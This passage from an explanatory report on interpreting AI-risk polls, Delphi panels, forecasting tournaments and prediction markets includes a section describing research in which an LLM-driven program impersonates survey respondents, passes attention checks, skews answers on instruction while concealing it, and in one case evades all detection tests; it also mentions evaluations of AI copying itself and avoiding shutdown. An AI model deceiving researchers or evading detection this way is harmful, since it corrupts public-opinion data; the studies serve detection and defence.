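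Careless respondents also distort results for small subgroups. Suppose a poll of 2,000 people includes 40 who actually work on AI and 100 who click at random, and that a fifth of the random clickers claim to work on AI. A third of the supposed AI workers are then careless. Bryson Gillette found that 52% of the AI workers it polled supported unrestricted development, but their most popular option was heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Some of these may have liked every option, and others may have answered without reading the questions.

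### AI programs that answer surveys

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that takes online surveys on its own (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). He ran it mainly on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each run he assigned it an invented age, sex, education, income, state and party, and it kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent. He gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It failed 10 of the 6,000, a pass rate of 99.8%.

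He then told the program to favour one side. Without such instructions, it named China as America's main military rival in 86% of runs. Adding one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China reduced that to 12%. When he told it to favour a political party, it changed its other answers but still reported its assigned party membership accurately, so an analyst checking the sample's make-up would have seen nothing odd.

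Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Those polls were nearly tied, but polls about AI usually aren't. To turn an even split into the 69% majority for a ban on superintelligence, about 38% of the answers would have to be fakes that all supported the ban. A smaller share could still distort the result. If one in ten of Jain's respondents had been a program that always answered "likely", the figure among the real respondents would be 19% instead of 27%.

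Researchers disagree about how often AI answers online surveys in place of people. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific paid for, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked machine-written. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was 16%. Westwood pointed out Prolific's financial interest and said that outsiders could not test its detector.

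The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who answered in person, to measure how often real humans fail. They then took the five tests that humans rarely failed and AI programs often failed, and used them on seven online platforms. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five, while the failure rate on the platforms ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. The platform samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents each.

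Suspected programs changed the results of a question about AI itself, which asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests rated it much more acceptable, and removing them lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the verified humans' 0.86. If programs' answers show less concern about AI than people's do, they could make the public look less worried than it is.

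One program, whose designer knew the tests in advance, always escaped detection. It cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues reason that nobody would use it to make money. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to change a poll's result. At that price, 52 fake answers would cost $324, though the person would also need accounts on the panel and invitations to the right poll. Westwood thinks polls that choose addresses or telephone numbers at random are probably immune, because nobody can sign up for them.

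People cheat too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports evidence of an international trade in survey accounts, in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with poor English who were answering for money. Survey companies can make cheating harder. Verasight (2026) requires a text message from a phone registered with a major US carrier and expels members who repeatedly rush or give the same answer throughout. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 8.6% of Verasight's respondents still failed.

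### Worry and priority

Voters can sincerely believe that AI may end humanity and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, only about 2% did both. Those who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely than everyone else to treat AI as a leading issue (roughly 7% compared with about 5%).

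Some voters may have said "likely" without much thought. Others may believe it but see nothing a politician could do, or expect it long after their lifetimes. The ranking question is also strict, because a voter who put AI third would count the same as one who put it last.

Other polls show the same gap. When YouGov asked about the effects of technology, 84% of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, twice the share concerned about the end of the human race. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 70% of US adults wanted the government to regulate AI much as it regulates food and drugs, but that 72% worried about it little or not at all in their daily lives.

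The February 2026 poll measured priorities as well as agreement. After rating the principles, respondents saw them two at a time and chose the one they supported more. The ban on superintelligence, which 69% had agreed with, won 43% of its contests and came 26th out of 33. Keeping humans in control of AI came first, winning 70%, and protecting children from exploitation by AI companies came second with 69%. Respondents had agreed with the sponsor's principles throughout the survey, but they gave the ban lower priority than rights over personal data.

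## Reading Delphi studies and forecasting panels

Poll respondents may think about a question on AI and extinction for a few seconds, while members of an expert panel can spend hours on it, read other people's reasons and change their answers.

A reader can judge a panel by how well it represents a larger group, such as all AI researchers, or by how often its predictions come true. A panel can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Ten gifted forecasters, for example, may predict accurately without representing any larger group.

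### How a Delphi study works

In the first round of a Delphi study, panellists give their ratings in private and can add written reasons. Before each new round, the organisers send everyone the combined ratings and the unsigned comments, and panellists can keep or change their answers. The process ends after a set number of rounds or when the answers stop changing. Anonymity should stop people from deferring to a famous colleague, and it lets them change their minds without embarrassment.

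Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran their three rounds in September, October and November 2025. They recruited panellists by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a self-nomination form online, and publicising the study through professional networks.

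They invited 826 people by the first two routes, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The response rate for the other two routes can't be calculated. If all 163 belong to the final panel of 272, the other 109 panellists (40%) joined by self-selection or something close to it.

That could matter for risks near the 10% line. Suppose the 163 invited panellists gave some risk an average 8% chance of turning catastrophic and the other 109 gave it 14%. The panel's average would be 10.4%, and the risk would count among those with at least a 10% chance. Publishing separate averages for each route would show whether this happened.

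Panellists rated only risks within their own fields, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for AI's lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. People who specialise in a risk may well think it more serious than their colleagues do. Each estimate also has more effect on the average in a small group. If one of the 34 raised their estimate for environmental harm from 10% to 100%, the average would rise by 2.6 percentage points.

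Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Dropout distorts a Delphi study if people who disagree with the group leave because they are tired of explaining themselves. The published number of raters for each risk matches the number of panellists who claimed expertise in it, including those who left, which suggests that the organisers kept the last answers of those who left. If so, any dissenters who left are still counted, but some of the "third-round" answers date from September. Organisers can check whether dissenters were more likely to leave by comparing the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

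### Learning or conformity

Panellists' answers often move closer together from round to round. They may have learned from each other's reasons, or they may simply dislike being the odd one out. Suppose that five panellists estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and that after each round everyone moves halfway towards the group's median:

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
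| A | 1% | 5.5% | 7.75% |
| B | 5% | 7.5% | 8.75% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 12.5% |
| E | 64% | 37% | 23.5% |
| Mean | 20% | 15% | 12.5% |

By round 3 the panel looks close to agreement and its mean has fallen by more than a third, although nobody has learned any new facts. If E had good private evidence, the panel moved away from the estimate of its best-informed member. The median stayed at 10% throughout, which is one reason to prefer it to the mean when a few people give extreme answers.

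Moving towards the group can be reasonable, because the opinions of equally well-informed people are evidence. An organiser could test how much the reasons matter by showing a random half of the panel only the distribution of ratings and the other half only the written comments. If the first half moved just as much as the second, the comments probably contributed little.

Saeri and colleagues showed panellists histograms, anonymous comments and summaries of the comments. An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries. A summary that gave too much space to one side could have influenced the whole panel at once. The survey was also pre-filled with each panellist's earlier answers. This saved time, but a panellist who reconsidered an answer and kept it looks the same in the data as one who clicked past it.

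The organisers defined consensus only for ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They did not define it for the probability of catastrophe, on which they report that experts "diverge sharply". The published percentages are averages of widely spread answers, so a figure of 10% does not mean that the 272 experts agreed on it.

### What the 272 experts estimated

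The panel's scale covered ten kinds of harm, and the top level had a separate threshold for each. These thresholds included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state, the global collapse of democracy, and power failures across several countries. The organisers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that. They left the next level's upper limit at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels.

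Panellists gave each risk two sets of probabilities. One assumed business as usual, in which governments and companies add no measures aimed specifically at AI. The other assumed "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the panel's average chances of catastrophe by late 2030 for the five risks it rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
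|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The widely quoted result that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic comes from the business-as-usual scenario. With pragmatic measures, the number falls to five. Panellists weren't asked which scenario was more likely, so neither figure is an unconditional forecast. The organisers acknowledge that the 10% threshold is arbitrary, and the interval for false information extends below it.

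The estimates for the 18 risks can't be combined into one probability, because the categories overlap and the risks may share causes. An AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between companies could make several other disasters more likely. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If one chain of events lay behind all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. The organisers didn't ask for a combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

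### Paying people to be right

Members of a forecasting panel estimate the chance of a precisely defined event, and the organisers can later check whether it happened. LEAP uses these checks to pay panellists partly for accuracy, with scoring rules designed so that panellists do best by reporting what they believe.

The Brier score is the best-known of these rules. Its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Reporting either 10% or 50% raises it to 0.25.

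Under the Brier score, misreporting adds the square of the gap between the reported and believed probabilities to the expected penalty. For rare events, this is almost nothing. A forecaster who believes 0.4% but reports 3% adds about 0.0007, a sixtieth of what a forecaster who believes 30% adds by reporting 50%. Forecasters therefore have little financial reason to care about differences that could decide whether a government treats extinction as a serious possibility. A logarithmic rule penalizes such errors more heavily.

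Paying forecasters for accuracy can't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. Payments for events in 2100 would come too late for most forecasters. For questions about years after 2030, the 2022 XPT tournament used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer these predictions were to the two groups' answers, the better the participant's score.

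Suppose Ann puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5% and the experts' to be 3%. She scores well if those two guesses are accurate, and her own 20% doesn't affect her score. The idea behind the method is that to predict what careful people will conclude, participants must study the same evidence. But it also rewards knowing the other participants.

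This problem arose in the XPT. Rose Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

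The best reciprocal scorers also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, although the expert group had only five members. This is a reason to trust the lower numbers if reciprocal scores indicate long-range accuracy, but nobody has shown that they do. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a high estimate was at a disadvantage when predicting others' forecasts in a tournament where most estimates were low.

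### The XPT results

XPT ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, with 169 participants. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for their written explanations. Most of the experts specialised in other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the AI experts' medians come from about 30 people.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
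|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human population falls below 5,000 | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The ESPAI's outcome was broader, since it also covered people surviving but permanently losing control to machines, so the AI experts' 3% is not evidence that they were less worried than the ESPAI's respondents, whose median was 5%. The smallest numbers in the table may also be unreliable, because the college graduates' answers changed a lot when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages.

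The superforecasters' estimate depends heavily on whether very capable AI arrives. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, they gave a median of 1%. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. These increases are approximate because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. The 1% figure is more relevant for readers who accept the superforecasters' judgement about danger but expect faster AI progress than they did.

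A forecaster who gives a risk a low probability may still favour spending money on it. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, at 4% against 2.13%. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They may have thought AI safety had too little money at the time.

### Eight weeks of argument

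In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

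Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or almost no economy. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments hadn't caused even these changes. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

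The institute then asked which events by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the most informative was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a gap of nearly 23. Another informative sign for both groups was whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be a reasonable response to other people's judgement, but it also means that a few people changing their minds early could move a group a long way.

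The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed more about speed and starting assumptions than about whether AI could be dangerous. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the fact that humans have driven many species to extinction.

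One commenter on the results argued that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the past contains no examples of one. Another replied that when a long theoretical argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, the argument is probably weak. Both points are fair, but the sceptics' record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, where history is a better guide than it would be for machines more capable than people.

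The project also shows that a panel's median means little when its members fall into two opposed groups. The organisers chose people whose views were far apart. A panel of all 11 sceptics and nine of the concerned experts would have reported a median near the sceptics' end of the range, while a panel of nine sceptics and 11 concerned experts could have reported one many percentage points higher. Publishing a separate median for each group avoids this problem.

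### Who is on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted LEAP to include the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the institute listed leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and added more names when too few people joined. The lists eventually held 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) had completed at least one survey by the first report. The share of invited people who joined may be higher, because the organisers drew random samples from some of the longer sources.

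Policy researchers joined at a higher rate than company staff (11% against 3.5%), so the organisers weight the answers to match the original lists. Weighting did not change the main results, and the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Both findings suggest that the mix of professions had little effect on the results. As with the ESPAI, though, we can't tell from them whether people with particular views on AI were more willing to join.

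LEAP gets more thought from each respondent than most surveys do. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The panel also shows when individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members in mid-2025 and again nine months later how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

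The gap between the two groups halved over nine months, which could be because they learned or because they conformed. AI improved a great deal in that time, and LEAP members can also see the rest of the panel's published forecasts.

### The 2026 forecasts of catastrophe

In LEAP's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked panellists to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

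| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. Panellists who worried about speed argued that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Others expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before one this large could happen.

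The fivefold difference between the scenarios by 2100 doesn't measure how much danger speed adds, because a world with rapid progress could differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation or more intense rivalry between countries. The 23% that LEAP's experts once gave for rapid progress can't be used as a weight to average the two columns, since it is a predicted share of panellists' votes, not a probability.

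XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of the same event by the same year without assuming rapid progress, while LEAP's experts gave 10% even when told to assume it. The difference is more likely to come from the institute recruiting different people than from a fall in concern about AI since 2022. LEAP includes economists and company staff as well as specialists in AI risk.

### Comparing the Delphi study with LEAP

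The two panels seem to contradict each other partly because they were asked different questions. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030, while the median LEAP expert gave 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. Changing one part of the question at a time shows how much of the gap comes from these differences.

| LEAP question | LEAP's median expert | Delphi average, dangerous capabilities |
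|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 21.5% |
| The same, by 2030 | 1% | 21.5% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2031, no assumption about progress | About 15.5% | 21.5% |

The first step is to compare the figures at the same deadline. LEAP's figure for 2030 is 1% with rapid progress and 0.08% with slow progress, which widens the gap to a factor of about 20 to 270. Extending the Delphi figures to 2100 would also widen it. A constant 10% chance every five years from 2025 would compound to 79% by 2100.

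Lowering LEAP's threshold has the opposite effect. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, some 800 times the million deaths that the Delphi panel counted as catastrophic. LEAP's smaller disaster has the same $100 billion damage threshold as the Delphi study's. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15.5% chance by 2031, which is approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products.

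Several differences between the two estimates may affect the remaining six-point gap, and adjusting for some of them would widen it. LEAP's event can involve as few as 50 deaths and covers every kind of AI-driven disaster, so its probability should be higher than the Delphi figure for a single risk. But the Delphi panel could also count harms to democracy and privacy, and some members may have added up many smaller losses to reach $100 billion.

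The Delphi figure is also a mean, while LEAP's is a median. In the ESPAI, the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9% and the median was 5%. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, their median would be about 12%, below LEAP's 15.5%. The panels may still disagree, especially since the Delphi organisers recruited specialists in AI risk, but the published numbers are not evidence of a twentyfold disagreement.

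Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a weak test, because estimates of 2% and 20% would count as consistent. They also note that their definition of catastrophe was much more lenient than XPT's.

### Scoring XPT's near-term forecasts

The outcomes of 38 of XPT's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

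| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of their four probabilities divided by the product of the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would get all of them wrong. The factor is probably closer to the ratio of the average probabilities, about 2.5.

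The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than the actual $7.50 per kilogram, with a median forecast of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. Across all resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate.

The average participant was much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula. This is a good reason to use the panel's median instead of the forecast of its most impressive member.

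The institute also checked whether the most accurate participants had different views on long-term dangers. The correlations were all close to zero, so forecasting accuracy in the XPT gives no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The outcome of one LEAP forecast also came early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers that 277 experts gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

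Fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before.

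According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion, so the result fits the question's wording about substantial assistance.

The median expert's forecast of 60% was not a mistake. The experts who gave 81% will score better than those who gave 30%, but an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten. If we knew nothing else about the two groups, the proof would favour the optimists by 2.7 to 1.

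The proof's date is more surprising than the proof itself. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months. A forecast of 81% would imply about 12%, and one of 30% would imply under 3%. On that assumption, such an early proof would have been more than four times as likely under the 81% forecast as under the 30% one, which favours the optimists. Panellists probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make such an early proof even more surprising.

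One proof can't show that the panel is generally too cautious. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be answered yes as soon as it happens, but can be answered no only once 2040 is over. Anyone who scores LEAP's long-range questions now will therefore find mostly events that came early. A fair test would use every question due by a given date.

In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open. Together with the XPT results, this is fairly good evidence that forecasting panels have underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

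Evidence about capabilities bears on catastrophe only indirectly. It makes LEAP's rapid-progress figures more relevant than its slow ones, but it can't show whether 10% is the right probability of catastrophe if progress is rapid. A panellist could correctly forecast AI's progress in mathematics and still misjudge whether capable machines would kill people.

If no catastrophe happens, we will also learn very little about whose forecasts were better. XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, and its AI experts gave 0.35%. If 2030 ends without such a catastrophe, the superforecasters will have given a probability of 99.99% to what happened and the experts 99.65%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.003 in the superforecasters' favour.

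The Delphi panel's estimates are easier to test because they are much higher. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by late 2030, the result will favour a 1% forecast over the panel's 21.5% by a factor of 1.26. Someone will first have to decide whether events such as a "global loss of privacy" have taken place.

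## Reading prediction markets on AI catastrophe

Forecasting panels can reward members for accuracy, but traders in a prediction market lose their own money when they are wrong. That gives them a reason to look for evidence, and to stay out when they know nothing. The incentive works only if winners can collect within a reasonable time, which is often not possible in markets on AI catastrophe.

### From a price to a probability

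On 10 October 2026 a contract on Polymarket, an exchange where people trade with real money, implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A "yes" contract pays one dollar if the event happens. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to collect 60 cents on average for every 40 cents spent, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% buys the opposite "no" contract for 60 cents, which pushes the price down. Trading stops when nobody with money to spare expects to profit from it.

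In 2004 Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, worked out what can be inferred about traders' beliefs from the final price. Suppose 100 traders have $10 each, care only about their average profit, and therefore put everything on whichever side looks underpriced. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no", because the exchange pays the winner out of the two stakes. If 40 traders think the chance is above 40%, their $400 buys 1,000 "yes" contracts at 40 cents. The other 60 traders' $600 buys 1,000 "no" contracts at 60 cents, so the two sides match. In this market, a "yes" price of 40 cents therefore means that 40% of the traders think the chance is above 40%.

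The average belief could still be anywhere from about 16% to 64%. If the 40 buyers of "yes" all think the chance of a pause is just over 40% and the rest think it is zero, the average is about 16%. If the 40 are certain of a pause and the rest think the chance is just under 40%, the average is about 64%. For a price p, the average lies between p² and 2p − p².

When traders have unequal budgets, the price depends on how much money is behind each belief and hardly at all on how many people hold it. Suppose nine traders with $10 each think the chance of some event is 2%, and one trader with $10,000 thinks it is 30%. The average belief is 4.8%, but the price settles at 30% because the nine can't afford to push it lower.

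Real traders are usually more cautious than Manski's and don't bet everything they have. A standard model of a cautious trader has them buy this many contracts, where a negative number means "no" contracts:

wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

The "yes" and "no" contracts must cancel out across all traders, which happens only when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. For the ten traders above, that price is 29.8%, so caution doesn't give the nine poorer traders more influence. But if wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the ordinary average.

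Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that, in a broad class of prediction market models, prices are usually close to traders' average belief. The gap was typically within a percentage point, but it grew when beliefs were more spread out. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* attributes much of the difference between Manski's result and markets' good forecasts to his assumption that traders don't mind risk. Opinions on AI catastrophe are very widely spread, so these findings are less reassuring for markets on that question than for election markets.

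None of these models implies that traders are representative of any wider population. People choose whether to trade, and those who think the price is about right have no reason to.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied to Manski that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief. It argued that supporters claim the price predicts events well, and that Manski had not offered a better way of combining what traders know. This is a good defence for elections, where people can compare thousands of prices with results, but nobody can make that comparison for extinction.

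### Why a contract on extinction has no sensible price

Suppose an exchange sold a contract that pays one dollar if AI causes human extinction before 2100. Nobody could collect after extinction, so the contract would never pay, however likely its buyer thought extinction was.

The "no" contract does pay, but only in 2100. At a 4% yearly return, a dollar due in 74 years is worth 1/1.04⁷⁴, or about 5.5 cents, in 2026. A trader who is certain that humanity will survive should pay no more than that. But each pair of contracts costs the two sides a dollar in total, so traders who want to make money would stay away.

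Someone could buy "yes" hoping to sell it later to a person who is more worried, but that person would also need to find a later buyer. Such profits depend on guessing how other people's fears will change.

An exchange could solve the problem with holding "no" by paying interest on traders' money, but the price would then be an even worse guide to opinion. "No" would be worth up to a dollar and "yes" would still be worth nothing, so the price of "yes" would stay near zero whatever traders believed.

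When a market pays no interest, the wait for payment distorts the price of any unlikely event that is years away. A trader who is sure the event won't happen can buy "no" for one dollar minus the price of "yes" and collect a dollar after T years. This beats a 4% annual return only if the price of "yes" is above 1 − 1/1.04ᵀ.

| Time until the contract pays | Highest "yes" price that a certain sceptic has no reason to correct |
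|---|---|
| 7 months | 2% |
| 3 years | 11% |
| 10 years | 32% |
| 74 years | 95% |

A price of 10% on an event three years away may mean that almost everyone thinks the event is impossible and a few enthusiasts are buying "yes". Someone who appears to work for Manifold, a play-money prediction market, conceded in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that long-term markets can be inaccurate because nobody wants to lock up money for ten years.

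Markets on disasters short of extinction have a milder version of the same problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025, with only seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, commented that AI would kill everyone in most cases where this happened. The market could pay "yes" holders only if more than 5% of people died and Manifold kept working. A trader who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance but expects the exchange to survive only half of such catastrophes would value a $1 "yes" contract at five cents.

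### Play money and scored forecasts

Manifold users trade in mana, which has no cash value, so when they buy a contract that can never pay out, they lose only mana they could have used elsewhere on the site. In June 2026, Manifold's *Markets by James Dillard* listed a contract on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders and 4.2 million mana traded.

A LessWrong user called Scrooge McDuck says that such prices "trade more like opinion polls", because holders of "yes" would be dead if they won and holders of "no" can earn more elsewhere. A commenter on a post by Kendiukhov, who had created a series of AI doom markets on Manifold, called the markets "mana-weighted polls". The 14% is therefore best read as a poll of self-selected users in which heavy traders count for more. Even if they all bet as though they could collect their winnings, their average belief could be anywhere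 between 2% and 26% under Manski's limits.

Prices in these markets are also inconsistent. In September 2024, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed two related contracts on AI wiping out humanity by 2030, one at 7% and the other at 12%. Under the rules of the 12% contract, Manifold would cancel the bets in 2027 and return everyone's mana, so nobody could win or lose and the price could show only what people were willing to say.

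A commenter on another Manifold contract, about human extinction from any cause before 2030, noticed that it was priced lower than a contract on extinction from AI. The commenter blamed the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more likely than the broader event that includes it, and added that the usual incentives for accuracy are reversed for extinction. Traders could ordinarily profit from such a contradiction by buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one, but here the gain would be tiny and years away.

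Some market prices reflect very few traders. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave AI a 66% chance of reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100 if there is an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and a 4% chance if the response is sufficient. Only two people had traded on it by May 2026, for a total of 230 mana. Someone could easily quote these prices as evidence that a sufficient response to an early catastrophe would cut the risk sixteenfold.

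A market's resolution rule can be unclear even when its question has a checkable answer. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), traders bet on whether the median answer in the next ESPAI would be above 5%. Automated accounts bought "no" at prices from 56% to 80%, partly because the 2023 round, whose median was exactly 5%, might count as the next one. The creator then explained that the 2024 round would decide the question, and extended the deadline to wait for its results. In May 2026 the price was 69%, with 49 traders and about 3,300 mana traded. The prices before the clarification partly reflected guesses about what the creator meant, so they were not purely forecasts of researchers' opinions.

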